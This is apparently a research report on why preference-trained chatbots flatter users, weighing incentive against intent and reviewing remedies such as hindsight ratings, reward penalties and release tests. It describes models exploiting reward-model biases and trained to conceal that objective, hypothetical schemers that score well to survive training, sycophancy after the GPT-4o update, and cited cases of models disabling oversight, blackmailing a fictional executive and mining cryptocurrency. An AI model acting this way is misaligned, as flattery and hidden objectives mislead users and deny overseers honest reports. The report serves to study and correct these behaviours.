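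A network trained by the same method, but with a memory and a record of its past rewards, behaves differently. When the rewarded lever is swapped, it pulls the wrong one a few times and then changes over, even though its parameters are now fixed. It has learned to track the reward because this worked during training. Whether reward becomes a goal therefore depends on the tasks and the information available to the network, as well as on the algorithm.

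Language models are somewhere between these two networks. They can use the text of a conversation as a memory, but that text doesn't normally include a running tally of their scores. Unlike the robot with the bin, they have also been trained on text about rewards and raters before preference training starts. Turner says in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that training could reinforce reward-seeking in a model that already has the concept of reward, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser by itself.

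Whether a system optimises reward also depends on what the system includes. One contributor to the debate notes that best-of-N selection searches directly for the answer with the highest reward. The policy, reward model and selector together therefore optimise reward, even though the policy that writes the answers has not changed.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, concerns which patterns of thinking cause training to keep them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several candidates. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at keeping its influence on how the finished model behaves. A schemer has an unrelated long-term goal and scores well only to get through training with the power to pursue it. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims, such as saying what the user wants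 to hear, that happened to score well.

In the idealised model, all three behave identically during training, because each does whatever training favours most. An observer therefore can't tell which of them is responsible by watching a model flatter its raters.

These three kinds of model could behave differently once in use. Suppose a chatbot has good reason to think that nobody will ever score a conversation. A kludge would flatter the user as before. A fitness-seeker would no longer have a reason to flatter. A schemer would do whatever served its long-term goal, which might include flattery if it needed the user's trust. This difference matters more than the flattery itself to a company deciding how far to rely on a model in unfamiliar situations.

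The follow-up acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection, which might be the dominant influence on AI systems' motives, and that those motives could change after release. It sorts the possibilities without showing how likely each one is. For ordinary sycophancy, a kludge seems the simplest explanation. Yao and colleagues found that even base models defer to claims in the prompt, so training can strengthen an existing tendency without the AI having a plan.

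### The argument that incentives are enough

The case for an incentive explanation rests on four premises.

1. On some prompts, answers with a certain feature earn more reward than answers without it.
2. The policy sometimes produces the feature, so there is something to reinforce.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common.
4. Nothing else in training or review cancels the increase.

If all four hold, the finished model shows the feature more often than the base policy did. None of them mentions what anybody wanted.

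The first three premises have good evidence. Shapira and colleagues found higher rewards for agreement on a large minority of prompts, and base models already produce some deference. The training objective implies that training will increase this deference, provided that the higher rewards also give deferential answers more weight at the optimization pressure applied. The fourth premise is the weakest because it depends on everything else a developer does. OpenAI's primary reward signal may have cancelled the increase until the April 2025 update weakened that signal.

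The unintended goblin habit seems to meet all four conditions, so incentives can evidently be enough to explain a tendency. Whether they were enough in another case depends on whether the conditions hold for that model and feature.

In *Goals Without Authors*, the research institute LawZero defines implicit agency as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify, and considers it a root cause of many problems, including sycophancy. LawZero argues that pretraining teaches a model to imitate people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then trains it to act more like an agent.

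The institute's evidence includes experiments in which models disabled their oversight or blackmailed a fictional executive, and a report from Alibaba about an AI agent that began mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers. This behaviour looks goal-directed, but some of the tests supplied the goal by telling the model to achieve it "at all costs". LawZero itself notes that Claude stopped the blackmail when told to put ethical principles first.

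None of these cases shows that a sycophantic answer comes from a goal. Since the four premises already lead to sycophancy, LawZero would need an example of behavior we would expect from a goal but not from a habit. LawZero is also promoting its own design, Scientist AI, as the alternative to current models.

### Why this does not rule out intent

An incentive can be enough to produce a tendency even if somebody also wanted it, and the tendency is then weak evidence of intent. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider sees a 20% chance that a company wanted its chatbot to flatter users. Flattery appears in 95% of cases where the company wants it, and in 80% of cases where it doesn't, because the ratings favour flattery anyway. Observing flattery should raise the outsider's estimate to only 23%.

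Suppose investigators find an internal message proposing flattery as a way to increase visits. If they would find such a message in 30% of the cases with intent and 1% of those without, the estimated probability of intent rises to about 90%. The stronger the incentive, the more an accusation or denial of intent has to depend on evidence other than the model's behaviour.

Even if we can prove that someone wanted a result, their wish may not have caused it. Nozick points out that everyone could aim at a pattern without their aim being what produced it. A manager might ask for a more flattering chatbot and be ignored, while another team adds a rating signal for its own reasons and accidentally makes the chatbot more flattering.

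### Keeping a reward after learning what it does

Incentive explanations become harder to defend over time. Nozick observes that Western markets mostly developed without a plan, then asks what to say about them if people now maintain them partly because they see what markets do. He also considers institutions whose designers arrange incentives to produce a pattern that the people inside don't see. Preference training fits this description once a company has measured a bias, because each rater sees only a few answers while the company sees the totals.

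Suppose a company adds a satisfaction signal in January without realising that it rewards flattery. In March, its tests show that flattery has risen by 15 points, but it keeps the signal until December because satisfaction has risen too. From January to March, incentives fully explain the flattery. After March, the company can stop the flattery and knows that its reward produces it.

Curren's remaining condition, effort, depends on the part flattery plays in the company's plans. A company intends the flattery if it keeps it as a means of bringing users back, but is only tolerating a side effect if it would gladly satisfy users without it. If both kinds of company were offered an equally popular version that doesn't flatter, the one tolerating a side effect would switch at once, while the other would first want to see the figures for return visits. Either way, the company knows by then what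 it is choosing, so it can no longer call the result an accident.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Four kinds of observation bear on the question. Two concern the company and two concern the model.

| Observation | Fits incentives or habit | Fits intent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Staff are surprised by the tendency and treat it as a fault | Staff propose the tendency, or defend it for its benefits |
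| The company removes the reward | It accepts lower ratings as the price | It looks for another way to get the same effect |
| The model meets a rater with unfamiliar tastes | It keeps its old behaviour | It adapts to the rater more than it would to anyone else |
| Someone asks the model about its behaviour | It answers openly, or gets the cause wrong at random | It hides the behaviour when admitting it would be costly, without training to do so |

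The clearest evidence of intent is a written instruction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an episode in which the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a conspiracy theory about South Africa because someone had sabotaged its system prompt. Someone wrote the instruction, so incentives aren't needed to explain the behaviour. The lack of such a record is much weaker evidence that intent was absent, since people don't always write down why they prefer one version of a model to another.

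When a reward ends, the company's response is better evidence of intent than the model's. Models in use normally receive no reward, so any habit that outlasts training continues without one, and its persistence is not evidence of a goal. The simple network, for example, kept pulling the left lever without a reward.

The test with unfamiliar raters needs a control. A model that learns that a grader likes bullet points may use them because it treats that preference as a request. Researchers therefore have to compare its response with how it responds when someone who isn't grading it has the same preference.

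Training can reinforce an answer simply because its mistakes are hard to spot, as may have happened with the models that Wen and colleagues trained. A misleading answer is therefore not by itself evidence that a model intended to conceal its mistakes.

### A launch approved on favourable ratings

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a hard case because OpenAI could have prevented the result and had some warning of it. By its own account, the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch. It was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, though this work was not yet part of its launch checks. Its published rules of behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

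OpenAI therefore foresaw the general problem, but whether it foresaw this instance is less clear. The company says it didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, despite some testers' doubts. If so, it probably didn't plan to make the model much more flattering.

Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI tried to make the model sycophantic, and the company soon withdrew the update even though it was popular in tests. The withdrawal is only modest evidence against intent, because a company that wanted subtle flattery would also withdraw a version that flattered too obviously.

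On this evidence, the best explanation is an incentive combined with a failure to test for a known risk. OpenAI hoped for balanced answers but based its launch decision on users' approval, much as the insurer Kerr described hoped for accurate payments but counted complaints.

### The claim that companies design for engagement

People who say a company designs its chatbot for engagement may mean that the company measures how often users return, that it chooses between versions of the model partly on this measure, or that it makes the model flatter users so that they return more often. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

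OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests include usage patterns, so it does measure engagement. The best evidence on how it chose between versions is the *New York Times* report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If their sources are right, the company knew that HH, the version it launched, brought more users back daily, and had heard its own staff object to the flattery. That doesn't show that OpenAI launched HH because of the return visits. OpenAI said it went ahead because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which could mean ratings, return visits or both.

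Neither account shows that OpenAI made the model flatter people so that they would come back. The staff who objected had noticed the flattery, and others may have judged that the gain in popularity justified it. The flattery would then be a known side effect, unless somebody valued it because it brought users back.

Lawsuits and company statements need the same scrutiny. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, so an allegation that a company tried to make users emotionally dependent still has to be tested. Emails, test results and sworn testimony that come out in the case are much better evidence. A company's statement that it doesn't pursue attention for its own sake is also weak evidence by itself, given what Kerr says about hypocrisy.

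Both sides' claims could be checked against past decisions where the version that brought people back most often was also less accurate or more flattering. A company that regularly turned such versions down would have a strong defence. OpenAI's withdrawal of HH is one example, though a weaker one, because the reporters say the version it restored was already too sycophantic.

### A model trained to exploit reward biases

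Most of the evidence so far concerns companies. The hardest case for the model's own intent is one that researchers built deliberately. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so, then had four teams try to uncover its hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

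Researchers first trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to numbers with unnecessary decimal places and to recipes that contain chocolate, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

The researchers then had the model answer ordinary prompts. For most of the answers, they used a system prompt to tell the model that the assistant's goal was to maximise its reward score without mentioning that it was doing so, and they started the model's reply with a plan to exploit the biases. A classifier counted how many biases each answer exploited, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers that exploited the most biases over those that exploited the fewest. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example they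 could find where one of them applied.

After DPO, the model also exploited those five biases more often. A goal of pleasing reward models would spread in this way, but separate habits would not obviously do so. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had internalised that goal.

The researchers also found an internal feature that became active both when the model applied several different biases and when it read the artificial documents. This suggests that the model linked the behaviours. But in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, so it is not a dedicated signal for pursuing reward. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether all the behaviours weakened together.

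Several other results make the goal look narrower. The model had read about the five held-out biases in the documents, so it only had to extend its behaviour from some items on a list to the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on only the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than before. They suggest that their filter had missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, and that the model learned to imitate the omission. The same scoring rule therefore produced either a general or a restricted tendency, depending on how the researchers used the scores.

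The most direct test for a goal used biases that the model had not seen before. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which described a preference for something like bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. The preference belonged to a reward model in some versions and to someone such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician in others. Varying who held the preference provides the control that a test with unfamiliar raters needs.

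Llama favoured the reward model's preferences only slightly more than the others, with largely overlapping margins of error, which is closer to a list of learned behaviours than to a goal of pleasing reward models. For a version built on Anthropic's Haiku model, the gap between reward models and everyone else widened by 11 percentage points over training, as expected if the model had that goal.

The concealment is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds, because the researchers trained it directly. They generated conversations designed to extract a confession and used DPO to favour answers that hid the objective. After this training, confessions fell almost to zero. When asked why it had given a probability both as odds and as a percentage, the model said that it simply found this helpful.

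Before that training, the model had readily blamed biases in its reward models, and had even added that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such things. A system that consistently pursued reward would have withheld the admission, since it could state the penalty. The model's pursuit of reward apparently didn't extend to questions about itself until the researchers added examples to its training.

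The experiment shows that training can produce behaviour that the intentional stance predicts fairly well, at least in one of the two models. It provides little evidence about whether ordinary preference training does the same, because the researchers supplied the list of biases, the goal and the concealment. If that model has an aim, the researchers put it there deliberately, so it is a poor example of a goal that emerged from incentives alone.

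### Responsibility and the choice of remedy

A company does not escape responsibility by showing that nobody intended the result. Nozick stresses that an invisible-hand explanation describes how a pattern arose without implying that the pattern is desirable, and that conscious intervention might do better. A company chooses what to reward and which models to release, so it should be judged by what it knew and what it could easily have checked. Failing to test for a known risk is a fault, keeping the reward after measuring the harm is worse, and asking for the harmful behaviour is worse still. Individual raters bear little responsibility, because none of them could see the pattern or change it.

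The choice of remedy depends even more on which explanation is right. If a model has learned a habit, a developer can find the reward that favours it, change that reward and retrain. If the model instead tracks what its raters want, the same correction might teach it to behave well only where it recognises that kind of rater. Testers would then need to vary who appears to be judging and include conversations where nobody appears to be. LawZero's proposal to replace current designs would make sense if hidden goals were the main cause, but it would be excessive for correcting a habit.

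Neither kind of retraining helps if the company wants the tendency. It could remove a reward signal that favours flattery and still end up with a flattering model by choosing the version with the most return visits. Kerr advises managers to start by finding out which behaviour their organisation currently rewards, and expects the answer to surprise them. At an AI company, that would include checking whether the staff who approve a launch gain more from a rise in daily users than from a fall in flattery.

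## What changes when the ratings or rewards are corrected

A developer whose model flatters users or leaves out bad news can change how raters judge answers, edit the reward computed from their judgements, take the reward from another source, or refuse to release a model that fails a test. Most studies of these remedies measure only the targeted bias, even though a correction can make something else worse.

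### Better conditions for raters

The easiest change is to the instructions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' overall scores tracked errors more closely when they had looked for errors first. Expertise may help less than hoped. Wen and colleagues' experienced readers still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, because they had too little time to check them. Giving the judge the missing material looks more promising, since accuracy rose in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, although they also changed other things.

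Independent raters would also help if the author-coupling conjecture is right, but Shapira and colleagues proposed it without testing it. Independent raters would do little about common misconceptions, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to favour the answer that confirms it.

### Ratings given after the consequences

When people rate advice before acting on it, they rate the outcome they expect, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. They tested this in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*.

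A simulated customer talks to the assistant and then buys one of three products or nothing. A "world model", a language model that predicts consequences, reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. A simulated evaluator then compares two such episodes, and PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these preferences.

The researchers score a purchase at −1 if it lacks the feature the customer needs. If it has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the assistant claims that one does, and the customer is 90% convinced. If that television would be the cheapest suitable one, the customer expects a score of 0.8 from buying it but gets −1. An honest assistant would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a score of 0. The lie therefore earns a higher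 rating than honesty if the customer rates the assistant before the purchase, but a lower one afterwards.

When Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of their choices fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and hindsight training also did better in a study with human participants.

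The method gives the assistant no incentive to deceive even an inaccurate world model, provided that the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. But the world model's mistakes can still bias the ratings. In the property-fund example, a world model that never predicts a suspension of withdrawals would let the assistant go on omitting the warning. Evaluators also see the conversation, not just the outcome, so they may still rate an answer higher for its charm. And it would be much harder to simulate what happens after advice about a marriage than after a purchase from a shop, where the product either has the feature or doesn't.

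### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, while endorsing users' mistakes no more often than the base policy did. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy for each prompt. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses the mistake:

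$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights, $e^{\beta r}$, of the endorsing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from an answer's reward multiplies its weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Endorsement keeps its original share when the two average weights are equal, so λ must satisfy $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, which gives the formula. If the correcting answers already have the higher average weight, training reduces endorsement without a penalty, so λ is zero.

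Every endorsing answer to a prompt receives the same penalty, so the relative odds of any two endorsing answers, or of any two corrections, are the same as under ordinary training. The model still learns whatever else the reward encourages, such as a preference for clear corrections over muddled ones.

If all endorsing answers have the same reward and all corrections have the same reward, a 60% preference for endorsement requires a penalty of 0.405 at any β. When rewards vary within either group, the required penalty can depend on β. In the earlier case, every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, 19 in 20 corrections have a reward of 0, and the last has a reward of 3. The average tilt is 0.85, but the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. Subtracting the whole tilt would reduce agreement more than the constraint requires.

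The guarantee covers only amplification, so if the base policy endorses a mistake 20% of the time, the corrected policy may too. Removing the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models would take a larger penalty or a different remedy.

A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement at its base level on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions need a detector that recognises endorsement. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the assistant will lose reward for agreeing with users who are right. Detection is hard when an answer endorses a view only through which points it includes, and the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

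The researchers proved the result but did not train a model with the penalty. The nearest test comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, they used best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, on feedback about 300 poems. With one reward model, sycophancy rose as N increased, but fell once they subtracted the score. With another, sycophancy fell as N increased even without the penalty, and the penalty lowered it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not report whether the selected feedback was good.

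### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, and its last layer turns that vector into a reward. To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged the vectors of verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to a length of one. Calling that direction $p$, they replaced each new answer's vector $h$ with

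$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, this removes the entire component along $p$. If $p$ were the horizontal axis of a graph, the point (3, 4) would move to (0, 4). The edit needs no retraining and relatively few labelled examples.

The edit reduced both the older DeBERTa model's preference for verbose answers and the newer models' tendency to reject correct answers for being verbose. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers treated any loss below five points as acceptable, which is generous, but this loss was small. When the edited models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

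For hedging, the researchers took the direction from pairs of answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". Removing it made the reward models more tolerant of hedging. They still scored plain answers higher on questions they got right, but now scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

The correction had mixed results for statements of low, medium or high confidence. With the correction strength α set to 1, the correlation between the preferred confidence level and accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At α = 0.5, the second model kept its original correlation. A developer would therefore have to tune α for each reward model.

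The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not use it to reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse. On questions that the AllenAI reward model could answer by itself, it favoured the user's suggestion 58% of the time when the suggestion was wrong (ideally 0%) and 99.6% of the time when it was right (ideally 100%). The model's internal signal for agreement overlaps too much with its signals for a good answer for the method to lower only the first figure.

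A reward model can detect a long answer without any knowledge of the subject, but whether agreement is a fault depends on whether the user is right. This difference makes the result less surprising. It may also explain why the penalty on poem feedback looked more successful, since that test did not check whether the penalty reduced deserved praise.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets but leave the model worse. Suppressing one bias in the reward can push the policy towards another, which is called bias substitution. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues produced an example by penalising response length.

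They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens it contained, and trained four copies with different random seeds at each setting. Their β is the size of the KL penalty, which is the inverse of β in this report, so their value of 0.02 corresponds to an optimisation pressure of 50.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
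|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The answers became shorter, as intended. But at the strongest penalty, the models were wrong more often on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

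Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" takes about a dozen tokens, so a penalty of 8 per 100 tokens lowers the reward by nearly one point. Skywork reward models already score hedged answers lower, and the penalty reduces their reward further.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points. A loss of hedging explains the rise in confidence more easily than the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the correction, or whether the models refused more questions. The size of the damage is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The results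 at the middle setting were inconclusive.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but a length penalty could plausibly affect it elsewhere. The same paper analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom the community had blamed. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Telling people that they behaved badly apparently takes more words, so a length penalty may also discourage criticism.

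### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal substitution

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model by checking whether it ranks the better answers in a fixed set above the worse ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or from overcorrection, which removes useful information along with the bias. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

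This is because the result depends on the base policy, which the test leaves out. Suppose the reward is half an answer's length score plus half its confidence score, both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Training directly raises average confidence by 0.5. By favouring length, it can also raise or lower confidence indirectly, if the base policy's longer answers are more or less confident than its shorter ones. The developer then removes length from the reward.

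| Correlation between length and confidence in the base policy | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise in confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The correction makes the policy more confident in one case and less confident in the other, even though both cases have the same original reward and the same corrected reward. Under either reward, a fixed set of answers therefore gets the same scores in both cases.

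Correcting a reward for length can reduce its correlation with length across all prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues subtract the part of the reward that an answer's length would predict. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models, the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With the AllenAI reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting, so a careful developer might do better, but could not have seen the need for tuning from the correlation across all prompts.

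The paper also proves that it would be enough for a developer to optimise one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare the true quality of their answers and every other unwanted feature. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second base policy. Even then, the developer can rule out substitution only among the features it measured, and it still needs a trustworthy measure of quality for open-ended questions.

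By this standard, none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has been shown to remove a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved the quality of trained or selected answers, but their developers did not track enough other features to tell whether the bias had moved. For the remaining thirteen, the developers did not isolate the effect on quality. None of the developers measured the confidence of the resulting answers.

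Some corrections failed badly. Balancing the preference data by length cut one reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would score. Liu and colleagues had more success by adding training examples designed to stop a reward model from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt. The resulting policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became shorter. That gain is large enough to take seriously, but without proof that nothing else got worse, it makes sense to check the new model's confidence and sycophancy before using it.

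Reassuringly, the survey lists Fein's method among the five methods with a failure, even though he co-wrote the survey. His method made the AllenAI model's choices worse on general prompts, while improving those of the other four models.

### Rewards from checks, rubrics and AI judges

For some tasks, developers can reward models without using raters' preferences. If a program checks a model's sum against the right answer, the model earns no reward for confirming a user's mistake, however pleasant its reply. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias towards agreement in such a reward as a fault in the checker, and they think their results support feedback based on rules or AI oversight. But they did not test whether those alternatives avoid bias. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepts a keyword can ruin a model's arithmetic. A checker that gives no credit for abstaining also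 rewards guesses.

Rubrics can correct omissions that raters miss. In the property-fund example, a length penalty reduced the share of answers warning that the fund can suspend withdrawals from 20% to 13%. If the developer keeps that penalty but adds a rubric item worth 0.30 for the warning, the warning's total reward becomes 0.25, and at β = 10 it appears in 75% of answers. But whoever writes the rubric has to know that the warning belongs in it, and a lenient judge might give the credit for a passing mention of "liquidity".

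Written principles cover more cases than rubrics for individual prompts. A developer could, for example, tell an AI judge to favour answers that correct a user's mistake before offering support. The judge still has to spot the mistake, which is a particular concern in arrangements like DeepSeek's, where the model being trained also judges the responses and may not recognise its own errors.

Reward models also have biases of their own. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored the same option differently depending on its place in a list. The scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, though the correlation was only about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in some cases.

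Comparing different judges can expose such preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit of the Skywork reward model used in the length experiment. Of 17 suspected features, the reward model favoured ten that a leading AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A second judge is a useful check on a reward model even if neither is reliable enough to supply the whole reward.

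### Tests that can block a release

Release tests are run on the finished model, so they can catch a bias from any source, including one introduced by a correction. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems (hallucination, deception, reliability and personality) block a launch. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first and publish each update's known limitations.

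These commitments address the failures OpenAI found in its own review, but the post sets no threshold for unacceptable sycophancy. Applying a threshold would also require a large enough test. A developer would need about 320 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement with mistakes from 5% to 11%, as in the earlier example of one added reward signal.

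The choice of measure matters as much. GPT-5 came out three months after OpenAI's promise. In Cheng and colleagues' independent test on harmful behaviour, it endorsed the user in 57% of the responses where it took an explicit position, but in about 5% of all responses. A company could truthfully report either figure, and neither shows whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

A company may also knowingly release a model with a bad habit, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 and its goblin metaphors. Relying on an instruction in the coding tool's prompt to suppress the habit was reasonable because the metaphor was harmless. If the habit were flattery, the model would still tend to flatter anyone who used it without the instruction.

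### The protest over GPT-4o

Users may resist a change even when the developer considers it an improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions". Others had built their working methods around GPT-4o's habits, or objected that paying customers should be able to choose.

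This is evidence that user demand can lead a developer to reverse a decision, but it is weaker evidence that people demanded flattery. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a more advanced model, and the two models differed in many ways besides how readily they agreed with users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger. Lai found that the loss of choice was strongly associated with protests about users' rights, but the study can't show that one caused the other.

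*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), by contrast, interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. That could happen without the model aiming for it, since people naturally defend something that makes them feel understood. But the grief interpretation fits poorly with the users who had lost a tool they relied on for work.

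The dispute continued after the first reversal. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, which developers use to build on its models. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Of these, 30% were about experiences with GPT-4o and trust in the company, 11% were about organised protest, and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

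A company could find out how much of this resistance concerns sycophancy by letting users choose between two versions with the same warmth, memory and writing style, one that agrees with them and one trained to correct their mistakes. If most users kept the version that corrected them, the company could adopt that training without losing them. If they switched to the one that agreed, user ratings would push the next model back towards agreement.
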